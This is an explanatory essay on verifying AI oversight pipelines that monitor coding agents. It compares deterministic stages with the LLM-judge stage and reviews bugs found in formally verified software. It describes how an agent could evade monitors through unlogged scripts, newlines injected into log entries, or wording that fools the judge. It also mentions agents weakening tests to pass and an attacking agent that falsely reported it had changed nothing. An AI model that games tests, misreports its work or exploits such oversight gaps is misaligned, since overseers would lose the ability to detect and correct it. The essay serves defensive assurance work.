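# Where assurance effort goes in AI oversight pipelines, and why the judgment stage is left unverified

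## What is an AI oversight pipeline, and what does it mean to verify one of its stages?

An AI oversight pipeline is the chain of steps that records what an AI system does, decides whether the behaviour was acceptable, and acts on that decision. Companies build these pipelines mainly to watch agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own by running commands, editing files and calling other software. Some steps are ordinary code. Others require interpretation, and a second AI model, called a monitor, usually handles those. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) that AI companies, outside organisations and governments already use such monitors. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, November 2026) describes them as the main oversight of the agents that developers run internally.

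The reason is that there are too many transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did) for people to read. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic, an AI company, searched its transcripts for models that had reached the open internet and flagged 9.2 million for closer review. One person reading a transcript a minute, without sleep, would need about 900 years to read all 481 million.

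Engineers can often prove the ordinary code correct, or test it until little doubt remains, but nobody knows how to do either for the interpretation step. How much this difference matters depends on what each step has to get right.

### Six stages around a coding agent

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to find and fix a bug that makes a test in the billing software fail. The agent works for an hour while a six-stage pipeline monitors it.

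1. Capture. Software around the agent writes each action to a log. A correct log holds every action once, in order and unaltered. That is a precise rule, provided someone has listed all the ways in which the agent can act. The list is the hard part. If the agent writes a script and runs it, a log of the agent's commands has one line for the script and nothing about the forty files that the script changed.

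2. Parsing. Code turns each line of the log into a record with a time, a command and a file path. A correct parser loses nothing, and engineers can write that down exactly: turning the record back into text gives the original line, so print(parse(x)) = x for every well-formed line x.

3. Hard rules. Code compares each record with fixed conditions, such as no writing outside the project folder and no connection to a host that is missing from an approved list. The correct output is a flag if and only if the record breaks a condition. This is as precise as rules get.

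4. The LLM judge. An LLM judge is a language model asked to grade, classify or flag the output or behaviour of an AI system; here it reads the whole hour's records and returns a score from 0 to 100 for how likely it is that the agent misbehaved. Say the agent never found the bug, and instead changed the test so that it expects the wrong total. No hard rule fires, because agents may edit tests and often should. A correct score would be high when the behaviour was unacceptable, and nobody has a precise rule for "unacceptable".

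5. Threshold and routing. Code raises an alert if the score is at least 70 or a hard rule fired, and sends the alert to the reviewer on duty. Again the rule is exact.

6. Human review. A person reads the alert and the transcript behind it, then dismisses the alert, undoes the change or stops the agent. The correct output is the right decision, and no rule settles that either.

Stages one, two, three and five are deterministic. They run ordinary code that gives the same output for the same input, and engineers can check that code against a precise rule. Stages four and six are judgment stages, where the output depends on interpretation by a trained model or a person. An engineer can configure a language model to give the same transcript the same score every time, but stage four is still a judgment stage because there is no rule for checking the score.

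Systems draw the border between stages three and four in different places. *Cadence* (2026), a paper on guiding coding agents, describes rule-based monitors that match an agent's actions against misbehaviour defined in advance, such as action loops or skipped phases of work. For broader categories of misbehaviour, recent systems use a language model to inspect the agent's actions. *TellOnce* (2026) presents a tool for making a coding agent remember corrections. The tool uses both methods, with programs evaluating the explicit conditions and a language model receiving the remaining rules and the evidence each one needs.

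When a rule can detect an error, there is a good case for using it instead of a language model judge. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) gives the example of a faulty operation that pairs every row of one data table with every row of another. The result is a valid table with plausible column names, and the paper claims that no language model examining its own output would notice the fault, while a rule that counts rows catches it immediately. A separate judge told to compare row counts might well notice it too, but the judge costs money and makes mistakes, and a line of code can do the same check.

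Real pipelines contain more judgment than the six stages suggest. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used public documents to reconstruct how a generic AI developer oversees its coding agents. They count fifteen controllers, meaning parts of the system that can constrain the agent or act on what it did. Five are AI models, six are people, and only four are infrastructure such as sandboxes and lists of permitted commands. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a pipeline with several learned stages: activation probes (small classifiers that work on a model's internal state), a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, with human response at the end.

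Pipelines also differ in when they act. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* covers offline monitoring, which examines an agent's actions after it has taken them, as in the running example. Other pipelines intervene before the action happens. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier whose flag blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. A mistaken flag therefore ends an agent's task before anyone has reviewed the flag.

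### From proof to assumption

A specification states precisely what a system must do. For stage five, it is "raise an alert if and only if the score is at least 70 or a hard rule fired". Once a system has a specification, the strongest assurance available is formal verification, a machine-checked proof that the program meets the specification under stated assumptions. For stage three, the proof would show that the code flags every possible record that breaks one of the listed conditions, including records nobody thought of, and flags no others.

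A proof's guarantee holds only under its stated assumptions. The trusted computing base is everything that the proof does not cover but that must be correct for the guarantee to hold. For the rule checker, it includes the proof-checking software, the processor and, unless someone has verified those as well, the compiler and the operating system. The verification boundary is the line between what engineers have proved and what they trust without proof. If they verify only the rule checker, the boundary runs between stages two and three, and when the parser garbles a file path, the checker will correctly apply its rules to the wrong path. Researchers have found bugs in verified software, many of them at such boundaries. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025), a paper on combining language models with formal monitoring, describes a similar limitation, that formal methods give strong guarantees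 but depend on complete models and static assumptions.

Testing establishes how code behaves only on the inputs tried. If a parser handles ten thousand log lines correctly, it is reasonable to hope that it will handle the next one, but the test doesn't prove that it will. Sometimes there are few enough possible inputs to test them all. Stage five decides whether to raise an alert using a whole-number score with 101 possible values and a yes or no from the rule checker. That gives 101 × 2 = 202 possible inputs, and testing all of them is as good as a proof for that piece of code.

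Neither method can do much to verify the judge, since both need a specification. An engineer can still measure how often the judge is wrong by testing it on a calibration set, a collection of cases with trusted labels. Suppose experts label 200 transcripts and find 50 real violations and 150 acceptable sessions. The judge flags 45 of the 50 violations, so its sensitivity, the share of real violations that it flags, is 90%. It passes 144 of the 150 acceptable sessions, so its specificity, the share of acceptable cases that it passes, is 96%. Because the set contains only 50 violations, the sensitivity estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 79% to 96%.

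A measured rate also applies to new transcripts only to the extent that they resemble the labelled ones, and that resemblance needs its own evidence. The rate can differ considerably from one population to another. In Anthropic's 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, one monitor flagged 96% of the conversations in one test set and 72% of the single replies in another.

Expert review is weaker still. A qualified person reads the judge's instructions and a batch of its verdicts, then decides whether they are satisfactory. Anthropic reports that its researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts to check the models that monitor training and score behavioural tests. They picked a substantial minority of these transcripts at random or by other methods that ignore the models' scores, and did not find many important misses. This is real evidence, and the random selection strengthens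 it. But it provides no rate that an outsider could recalculate, and it depends on the reviewers' ability to recognise misses.

A claim can also be assumed, meaning that people rely on it without any evidence for that specific claim. Assumptions are easy to overlook when related claims have good evidence. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, studied monitors that judge a model's written reasoning, and found that evidence for one link in the chain from model to verdict did not support the next link. In one of their cases, a jury of language models scored lower than it would have by always giving the most common label, even though it had the reference answer. They want each link in an oversight claim marked as supported, unsupported or assumed, with any conclusion that rests on an assumed link treated as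 conditional at best.

### What "verified" can mean

If the company in the example announces that it has verified its oversight pipeline, the announcement could be answering any of three questions.

Verifying a stage can mean checking that it ran as written. Evidence for this could be a fingerprint of the deployed code that matches the reviewed code, or a record of runs with no gaps. Such evidence is as available for stage four as for the others. The company can show which model it used, with which instructions, and that the score at 14:03 was 12, but this does not show that 12 was the right score. Checking that the stage ran still matters, because in practice judges do not run on everything. According to ai.rud.is (2026), one of Anthropic's monitors in August 2026 covered 25% of impactful tool calls from common coding-agent software and 0.2% of other internal traffic that showed signs of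 tool use. Agent sessions are long, so roughly half of the text from that coding-agent software still reached the monitor at some point. The judge's accuracy is irrelevant for a transcript that never reaches it. monika_j and Hobbhahn therefore treat coverage as a separate claim from the claim that monitors would detect a rogue agent.

A proof or an exhaustive test can settle whether stages two, three and five meet their specifications. For stage four, engineers can specify only the format of the output, a whole number between 0 and 100, so a judge that returned 0 for every transcript would meet the specification.

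The deterministic stages lose some of their advantage when the question is whether the specification matches what people wanted. A useless parser that copies the entire line into a single field would satisfy the parsing rule from stage two, even though the rule sounds strict. The hard rules raise the same problem on a larger scale, because somebody has to decide which folders and hosts belong on the lists. In the public record, Carlucci and colleagues found access control, command allowlists, automated tests and sandboxes named and specified, but no mention of who writes the policy that each of them enforces. They warn that without such an owner, the rules can drift as people add exceptions that each seem sensible. Having a language model write the specification does not remove the difficulty either, since Ferrando warns against accepting model-written specifications at face value.

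For the LLM judge, the last two questions are the same, because the only full specification is what people wanted. A company should write guidelines for the judge, but to apply a rule like "do not weaken a test to make it pass", someone or something still has to decide whether a particular edit weakened the test or corrected it.

Developers can combine this evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the billing software, it might argue that the company would notice sabotage by the agent within a day, citing proofs for stages three and five and an error rate for stage four. The format comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls it an "aspirational north star" and concedes that equal rigour is hard to reach for AI. Residual trust is what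 a reader must still assume after all the proofs, tests and measurements. In the example, this includes assuming that next month's transcripts will resemble the 200 labelled ones, and that the experts labelled those correctly.

### The thesis to test

The thesis is that assurance effort concentrates on stages one, two, three and five, while most of the error comes from stage four. Either the claim about effort or the claim about error could be false even if the other is true.

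The claim that the judgment stage goes unverified fits at least one published pipeline badly. Anthropic tested its main monitor, which does the judging, under more than a dozen conditions. The evidence is thin for the next step, a filter that discards 95% of the monitor's flags before any person sees them. To test the filter, Anthropic inserted five transcripts from an internal attack exercise into a day's traffic, and four got through. It also updates the filter regularly without measuring how many real cases each change loses. Twice, the monitor flagged the model's accidental deletion of large numbers of computing jobs, but the pipeline didn't pass the flag on, probably because the filter emphasizes more serious risks. GovAI criticizes Anthropic more generally for publishing how often monitors flag constructed attacks but not how often those attacks reach human review, a gap that a test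 with five transcripts does little to fill.

The filter relies partly on automated summaries to pick out the most worrying actions, so it is not plain code like stage five. One could therefore count it as judgment and keep the thesis that judgment is left unverified. But the neglected judgment would then be the sorting that happens after the LLM judge, and a company could measure that judge with great care and still not know what reaches the reviewer.

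## How much does the weakest stage limit the whole pipeline?

When the agent in the running example changes the billing test to expect the wrong total, no hard rule decides the case. The company catches the change only if the log records the edit, the parser keeps it intact, the judge scores it at 70 or more, the routing code sends the alert to a reviewer, and the reviewer recognises the problem. Engineers call this a series system because if any one step fails, the company misses the change.

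### Multiplying the stages

In a series system, the chance of catching the violation is the product of the stages' success rates:

P(caught) = p(capture) × p(parsing) × p(judge) × p(routing) × p(reviewer)

No rate is above 1, so the product cannot exceed the lowest rate. NIST's *How can you evaluate reliability from the "bottom-up"*, a page in the US standards agency's engineering handbook, lists two assumptions behind the model, that parts fail independently and that the first failure brings down the whole system.

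Suppose, using made-up but plausible rates, that capture works 99.99% of the time, parsing 99.9%, the judge 80%, routing 99.99% and the human reviewer 90%. Multiplied together, these rates mean the company catches about 71.9% of such violations. Out of every 1,000, it misses about 281. The judge accounts for about 200 of those, the reviewer for 80, and all the code combined for about one.

If engineers made every line of code perfect, the catch rate would rise to 0.80 × 0.90, or 72.0%. Raising the judge from 0.80 to 0.90 without changing the code would give about 80.9%, roughly a hundred times the improvement. On these numbers, a company that spends its assurance budget on proofs about the parser wastes most of it.

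### False alarms

The product leaves out the acceptable actions that the judge flags by mistake. Suppose the judge scores actions one at a time, and 10 of the day's 100,000 actions are violations. With a sensitivity of 0.80, it flags 8 of them. With a specificity of 0.99, it also flags 1% of the other 99,990, or about 1,000 acceptable actions, so only about one alert in 126 is real. Raising sensitivity to 1 would add two true alerts, while raising specificity to 0.999 would remove about 900 false ones.

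This is an old problem in computer security. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* considers a small network with 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. Even if a detector catches every intrusion, one false alarm per 1,000 harmless events means that only 2% of alarms are real. Axelsson expected a security officer to learn to ignore such alarms, but based this on studies of operators in places like power stations and paper mills, since nobody had run the experiment on intrusion alarms.

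The reviewer's 0.90 therefore depends on the judge. At a minute each, 1,008 alerts take almost 17 hours to read. If the reviewer reads only 200 of them, picked at random, each true alert has a one in five chance of being read, and the pipeline's catch rate drops from 72% to 14%. Reading the highest-scoring alerts first would help if true alerts tend to score highest.

### Where the product misleads

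The false alarms show that the stages aren't independent, but dependence alone has a limited effect. If the judge would catch 80% of all violations and the reviewer would recognise 90% of them, the share caught by both is between 70% and 80%. It is 80% if the reviewer fails only on violations the judge also missed, and 70% if the reviewer fails only on violations the judge flagged. The bigger danger is that an average rate is badly wrong for a particular violation, for which the actual rate can be as low as zero with code.

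*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) explains that a program that fails on some input will fail on it every time until someone removes the fault. The randomness lies in which inputs turn up, so a parser with a success rate of 0.999 doesn't have a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on each input. Suppose the parser cuts off any file path that contains a space, and one log line in a thousand has such a path. Across the company its success rate is 0.999, but if the billing team keeps its tests in a folder called "unit tests", the rate for edits to those tests is zero. The judge then reads a record with the wrong file name, and running the judge again won't recover the right one. An LLM judge has blind spots too, but they are probably less absolute, so it still catches some cases of a kind it usually misses.

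Testing on ordinary inputs gives limited protection against this. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that it takes about 46,000 test cases without a failure to be 99% confident that the failure rate is below one in 10,000. It is easy to run that many cases on a parser, but the result holds only for the mix of inputs in the test. They also cite a study of large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults found were so rare that each would cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of use.

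An agent that wants to hide a change doesn't have to wait 5,000 years for a fault. It can look for the input that triggers the fault, or for a hole in the log. In the running example, the log records the command that starts a script but none of the files that the script changes. Let f be the share of violations that agents commit through scripts, and assume that the log misses all of these. The catch rate is then (1 − f) × 72%, which falls to zero if all violations go through scripts, however accurate the judge is. Closing the hole brings the catch rate back to 72%, while leaving it open and raising the judge's accuracy to 0.90 gives (1 − f) × 81%. The two are equal when f is one ninth, so fixing the log raises the catch rate more than improving the judge does if more than about 11% of violations go through scripts.

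The best argument for proving things about the deterministic stages is that an opponent can choose the inputs. A proof that the parser loses nothing covers every well-formed line, including the ones an opponent would pick, while an average error rate does not. But the proof wouldn't close the script hole, because that mistake is in the list of actions to log. An opponent can also search for wording that fools the judge, and no proof is available to rule that out.

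Logs can also fail without an adversary. On November 14, 2024, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare lost about 55% of the logs it normally sends to customers for roughly three and a half hours (Cloudflare, 2024). According to CyberInsider's *Cloudflare system outage results in loss of customer logs*, a bug in an update sent a blank configuration to the service that forwards the logs. Engineers reversed the update within five minutes, but the recovery triggered a dormant bug in a mechanism meant to prevent data loss. If traffic is even and nothing else goes wrong, the capture rate over a year would still be about 0.9998, which would barely lower the product of the stage rates. But an oversight pipeline with the same outage would have a catch rate of 32% during those hours.

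A single setting can also disable several stages at once. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting, meant only for internal use, that stopped the system from blocking dangerous biological content and from logging flagged traffic, so none of that traffic reached later review. Anthropic eventually had a model search everything the human users had written in the affected period, which was possible because the raw transcripts still existed. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams. Testing that the block and the log were switched on might have prevented this, but a better classifier would not have.

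### When a second layer helps

A company can also add a second judge and raise an alert if either one flags the case. The two judges then work in parallel, so a violation goes undetected only if both miss it. If each judge missed 20% of violations and their misses were independent, together they would miss 0.20 × 0.20, or 4%.

Judges built in similar ways tend to miss the same cases. *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (2026), a paper on organising software work between people and AI agents, models this with a common shock. With probability ρ a case falls in a blind spot that all the judges share, so that they miss or catch it together, and otherwise they err independently. If each judge misses a share p of violations, K judges miss

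ρ × p + (1 − ρ) × p^K

With p at 0.20 and ρ at 0.5, two judges miss 12%, and ten judges still miss 10%. Adding more judges cannot bring the miss rate below ρ × p. Real panels seem to behave this way. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine models provided about as much information as two independent votes, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors.

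Even judges that share only the task tend to make errors on the same cases, because some violations are harder to spot than others. Let m be the chance that a check misses a particular violation. Two separate runs of the check both miss it with probability m², and the average of m² over all violations equals the square of the average m plus the variance of m. Assuming independence gives only the square of the average, which underestimates how often both runs miss a violation unless every violation is equally hard to spot.

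In *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, Watts and Sokol compared predictions of this kind with results. Six runs of a model voted on each of a chatbot's replies, and a reply was released if at least four approved it. In a task where the chatbot had to keep a password secret, an estimate that treated all bad replies as equally hard to spot predicted that 2.2% of released replies would be unsafe, but 3.2% were. The same estimate was almost exactly right in their other task, on mathematics problems, so the size of the effect varies.

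A second layer can help even if it is similar to the first. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Yet groups of three versions that took a majority vote were, on average, about ten times as reliable as single versions.

Two checks that fail on different cases can do better still. Suppose half of all violations are forbidden network connections and half are weakened tests. A judge misses 35% of the forbidden connections and 5% of the weakened tests, or 20% of violations overall. A rule catches every forbidden connection but no weakened tests, so it misses 50% overall. Running the judge twice leaves 6.25% of violations undetected, even if the two runs err independently on each case. Combining the judge with the rule leaves only 2.5%, although the rule misses far more violations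 on its own than the judge does.

Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, found the same pattern in an experiment on railway signalling software. Students looked for eight planted faults in each of two programs, some by reading the code and others by testing it. One of the faults was missed by 15% of the readers and 94% of the testers. In the program with that fault, two rounds of reading would miss an expected 25.3% of faults and two rounds of testing 32.9%. One round of each would miss only 17.9%, less than the 21.7% expected if the two methods missed faults independently. One round of each was also the best choice for the other program, but it did slightly worse than independence would predict.

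Combining different checks can help less when other steps come before them. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) followed 346 planted falsehoods through four AI agents working in sequence. After the first agent, an LLM judge caught 72.0% of them and a check based on retrieving documents caught 91.9%. At least one of the two caught 97.7%, exactly the rate expected if their misses were independent. After the fourth agent, at least one caught 76.3%, compared with the 83.8% expected under independence. Each check caught fewer falsehoods by then, and their misses overlapped more. In the coding pipeline, a summary that leaves out the edited file would hide that file from all the judges, however many there were.

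### Where the next hour of work should go

Nuclear engineers have long faced the question of which part of a system to work on. Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983), in *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*, written for the US nuclear regulator, separate two meanings of importance. Risk reduction worth tells engineers where an improvement would reduce the risk most. Risk achievement worth tells them which parts they most need to keep working. By the formulas in Haugen and Rausand, in *Importance of Basic Events*, the former is the present risk divided by the risk if the part never failed, and the latter is the risk if the part has failed divided by the present risk. Taking the risk to be the chance of missing a violation, the example gives:

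| Stage | Success rate | Catch rate if the stage were perfect | Risk reduction worth | Risk achievement worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | 0.9999 | 71.9% | 1.00 | 3.56 |
| Parsing | 0.999 | 72.0% | 1.00 | 3.56 |
| Judge | 0.80 | 89.9% | 2.78 | 3.56 |
| Routing | 0.9999 | 71.9% | 1.00 | 3.56 |
| Reviewer | 0.90 | 79.9% | 1.40 | 3.56 |

The judge is by far the best place to look for improvement. But the last column has the same value in every row, because in a series system the whole pipeline fails if any stage fails.

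This suggests first planting a few violations of each kind that matters, following them through the whole pipeline, and fixing any stage that loses every example of a kind. After that, an hour of work helps most at the stage where it produces the largest proportional rise in success rate, since a rise from p to p + Δ multiplies the whole catch rate by 1 + Δ/p. Removing every fault from the parser would improve the catch rate as much as raising the judge's success rate from 0.80 to 0.8008. When the reviewer can't keep up with the alerts, cutting false alarms should probably come first.

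Planting violations tests the stages together, so evaluators don't have to assume that the stages' errors are independent. GovAI wants companies to publish the share of planted violations that reaches human review, which it found missing from Anthropic's reports. It gives little weight to OpenAI's report that its monitor flags every transcript that employees had independently flagged, because employees may catch only the obvious cases.

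The rule has limits. Planted violations reveal holes only for the kinds of violation someone thought to plant. Nobody knows in advance how much an hour of work on the judge will help, and the judge's 0.80 is an estimate from a limited number of labelled cases. The ranking also assumes that violations keep arriving in the same proportions, but an agent trying to avoid detection will change those proportions as soon as it finds an easier way through.

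## Where do formally verified systems still fail?

A proof covers every input, so it should work well against an agent looking for an easier way past a check. Several researchers have studied how well proofs work in practice by looking for bugs in formally verified software.

The first large study looked at distributed systems, in which several computers keep copies of the same data and must agree on it even when messages get lost and machines crash. The protocols for this are notoriously hard to implement. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, whose developers had proved that their code implements such a protocol. The researchers read the code, ran it while a tool caused network and disk faults, and checked whether bugs from one system also appeared in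 the others.

"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" found 16 bugs in the systems it examined. Eleven were in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the proved part to the network, the disk and the operating system. Three were in the verification tools and two in the specifications. The researchers found none in the proved protocols, although they spent more than eight months searching and looked for protocol bugs in particular.

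By contrast, a year of bug reports from four unverified systems included 12 protocol bugs, at least one in each system. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing total bug counts, because the unverified systems are much larger and have far more users, while the verified ones are research prototypes. Still, the lack of protocol bugs found in the verified systems is good evidence that the proofs work, since they should rule out such bugs.

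Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025) lists three causes of bugs in verified code, all of which have occurred: the proof relied on a false assumption, established the wrong property, or was invalid.

### False assumptions about the surrounding code

Verdi's developers assumed that one read from the network returns a client's whole request, so the server crashed when a request arrived in pieces. Verdi also used line breaks and spaces to separate commands, but did not mark those characters when they were part of a client's data. A client could hide a second command inside the first, and the server would run both.

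The billing company's pipeline could have the same fault. If the log has one line per action and the agent puts a line break in a file name, one action becomes two log lines, and the agent chooses what the second one records. Both lines are well formed, so the parsing rule from stage two, print(parse(x)) = x, holds for each of them. A valid proof of that rule wouldn't help, because the fault is in the code that writes the log.

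One of Verdi's bugs even occurred in code generated from the proved part. When a server fell behind, a function listed the entries it had missed, calling itself once for each entry. If the server had missed more than 500,000 requests, the function ran out of memory and crashed. The developers had proved that the function computes the right list, but the proof didn't cover its memory use.

Cryptographic software shows the same pattern. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs, two libraries from the company Cryspen. Nine were in unverified code, and one of those caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Kobeissi works at Symbolic Software, which has been in an open dispute with Cryspen and later released a competitor to hpke-rs. But the faulty lines are public, and Cryspen has fixed several of them.

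Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen’s libcrux* (2026) explains one of the nine, in the code that checks digital signatures. A signature contains a list of numbers, and the standard requires the checker to reject it if any of them is too large. In the smallest version of the scheme, every number must be below 130,994, but a programmer doubled one constant, which raised the limit to 262,066. The signature format can't hold a number above 131,072, so the check could never reject anything. Honest signers stay below the real limit, so their signatures would not reveal the fault. But a malicious signer could produce signatures that libcrux accepted and every correct implementation rejected.

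This check is much like a hard rule in stage three. A rule that can never fire produces the same log as a rule with nothing to catch, so the company could easily mistake a broken rule's log for evidence of good behaviour. A single test with an oversized number would have exposed the fault in the libcrux check. Cryspen had listed 27 modules of this part of libcrux for verification, mostly arithmetic and encoding, but not the top-level code that decides whether a signature is valid.

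Unverified code can also mishandle a correct result from verified code. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) describes a verified decryption function that correctly returned an error when someone had tampered with a message. The unverified code that called it crashed the whole program when it received the error, so one bad message could take down a service. A programmer had written the correct error handling but had disabled it.

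The third example is lean-zip, a file compression program that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean, a programming language that can also check proofs. Its main theorem is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a 2026 attempt to break it. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation so that the AI agent running the attack wouldn't know about the proofs and give up early. The agent ran the program 105,823,818 times on inputs that a tool repeatedly mutated to find crashes.

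Testing of lean-zip found no memory faults in the application code, but it did find two bugs, both of which a 156-byte file could trigger. Compressed archives begin with a header that gives the size of the contents. Lean-zip's archive parser, which has no theorems proved about it, used that size without checking it. If the header gave a size of several exabytes, the program ran out of memory and crashed.

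The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs. To store n bytes, the runtime requests 24 + n bytes of memory. The sum wraps around to 0 at 2^64, so if the header gives n as 2^64 − 1, the runtime requests 23 bytes and then tries to read the whole file into them. This bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to April 2026. lean-zip's main theorem couldn't have prevented either crash, because it covers only files that lean-zip itself compressed, and an attacker can write a file by hand.

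### Specifications that were wrong

If a client of a distributed system doesn't get a reply, it resends its request, and the server should recognise the duplicate and carry out the request only once. IronFleet's code did this, but its specification didn't require it. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this feature by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the omission and didn't consider it a bug, because their definition of correct behaviour left duplicate requests for the application to handle. But a company that built a payment system on IronFleet might have assumed that IronFleet handled them.

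The specification of libcrux had a plainer error. ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on a secret key, shrinks numbers to d bits and later expands them again. To expand x, a program multiplies it by 3,329, divides by 2^d and rounds to the nearest whole number. The usual way to round a division is to add half the divisor first and then drop the remainder:

correct formula: (x × 3329 + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d

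formula in the specification: (x × 3329 + 1664) / 2^d

The 1,664 is half of 3,329, which is right for the shrinking step, where the program divides by 3,329. Someone seems to have copied it into the expanding step. With d = 1, the specification turned 0 into 832 instead of 0. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (Cryspen spun off CE Labs later in 2026) states that the formula is wrong for every input at the sizes it lists. This is slightly exaggerated, because at d = 11 it and the correct formula agree on 1,408 of the 2,048 inputs.

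The running code used the correct formula, so the error in the definition didn't affect any user's messages. The error could go unnoticed because Cryspen's build settings made the proof tool accept the relevant module without checking it, although the documentation listed the module as verified. An attempt to complete the proof should have failed and revealed the error, because the code and the definition computed different things. Symbolic Software, however, argues that complete proofs would only have shown that the code matches the wrong definition.

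Kobeissi counts at least four faults inside the verified part of the two libraries. Three of them are a missing step in the encryption specification, a false statement in a proof, and a definition of multiplication that ignores its second input and squares the first. Symbolic Software doesn't report that any of the four made the running code produce a wrong output. These faults made the proofs less trustworthy, whereas the faults in unverified code could harm users directly.

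Cryspen replied on February 12, 2026, a week after Kobeissi first submitted the paper. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) writes that the guarantees cover only verified modules, that bugs have repeatedly turned up in the unverified code around them, and that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. Bhargavan also notes that libcrux was still a pre-release library.

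This reply was reasonable given what Symbolic Software had published by then, which concerned unverified code, but it doesn't address the later findings. Symbolic Software announced three of the four inside faults within days of the reply and the fourth on February 19, and Kobeissi then rewrote the paper to include them. Bhargavan's general point still holds, since nine of the thirteen vulnerabilities were where the reply said to expect them. The reply had also acknowledged that specifications can be wrong, since HACL*, an older verified library whose code Cryspen reuses in libcrux, had two such errors in nine years.

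### "Verified" without a valid proof

IronFleet's developers verified programs with a build tool that ran the prover and searched its output for the line giving the number of errors. If the prover crashed, that line showed zero errors, and the tool stopped reading before the next line, which reported the crash. The tool then passed any program, even one that asserted a falsehood. This could happen in practice because IronFleet came with incompatible libraries that made the prover crash.

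In libcrux, nobody ran some of the proofs. One proof included the false claim that a function's outputs always fit in one bit, when they are 12-bit values that go up to 4,095. Cryspen's build skipped slow proofs by default, including this one. Bhargavan replied that developers must re-verify all the code before merging any change, but Symbolic Software searched the repository and found no automated check that switched the slow proofs on. flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a blog post that sides strongly with Kobeissi, puts the share of deployed ML-KEM code whose proofs get checked at 58.4%.

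A tool can also run every check and still accept something false. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* presented a few lines of nonsense that Lean accepted as a proof of the theorem. The error was in a function that extracts part of a text, not in the kernel, the small core of Lean that checks each step of a proof. By its mathematical definition, the function returns an empty text when asked for one byte at an extremely distant position, but the compiled version returned the entire original text.

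Lean has an optional feature called native_decide, which lets a proof run compiled code and accept the result. Trail of Bits used it to prove that a piece of text was both empty and not empty. Anything can be proved from a contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem. Proofs that don't use native_decide don't depend on the compiler in this way, and Lean can list a theorem's assumptions, including the one the feature adds. Lean's developers fixed the bug within five days, but people rely on the feature for serious work, including a verification of cryptographic code at Microsoft.

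In one case, the proof was valid and every tool worked, but the program could still print the wrong verdict. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents build programs that check the answers of automated solvers. A solver may report that a set of conditions has no solution, for example that no attack on a system is possible. Nobody can confirm this from the answer alone, so the solver also writes a certificate, which a small checker goes through step by step. The agents proved that if the checker accepts a certificate, the conditions have no solution.

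To test the proof, Philipp used mutation testing, which means damaging a program on purpose to check whether verification then fails. One damaged version swapped the two calls that end the program, one for acceptance and one for rejection. It passed verification and then printed "verified" on every rejection, because the proof covered the decision to accept but not the printing of the result afterward. All six damaged versions of this kind that Philipp tried passed verification.

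Philipp then extended the proof so that the program can announce acceptance only where the agents have proved that the certificate is good. Verification then caught all 23 damaged versions of this part, including the original six, but it still didn't cover the code that displays text on the screen. In a later exercise, an AI agent instructed to attack the system changed that code so that a setting on the computer could replace the printed verdict. The altered checker passed verification, and the agent stated in its final report that it had created nothing. In response, Philipp froze the files that contain this code, so that any change to them raises an error.

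The billing company could do everything right up to stage five and still make the same mistake. If stage five decides correctly but the code that sends alerts swaps "alert" and "no alert", the reviewer gets thousands of harmless sessions and none of the suspicious ones. That error would be obvious within a day, but one that drops only the alerts from the billing team might last for months.

Kobeissi (2026) also shows, in *Verification Facade*, that someone could create such gaps deliberately. The paper studies hax, the tool that translates Cryspen's code into a form a prover can handle, and presents five programs that pass their tests and translate without a warning, yet contain a security gap. Kobeissi wrote these programs as demonstrations and didn't find them in released software. They matter most if the programmer might be an adversary, which is how Philipp treats AI agents rewarded for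 passing verification.

### How much credit the proofs deserve

Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol bugs. They explain this by noting that proved code fails only if the developers make one error in the code and another in the specification or verifier that hides the first. This resembles a pair of checks that fail on different cases, except that the proof covers every input within its assumptions.

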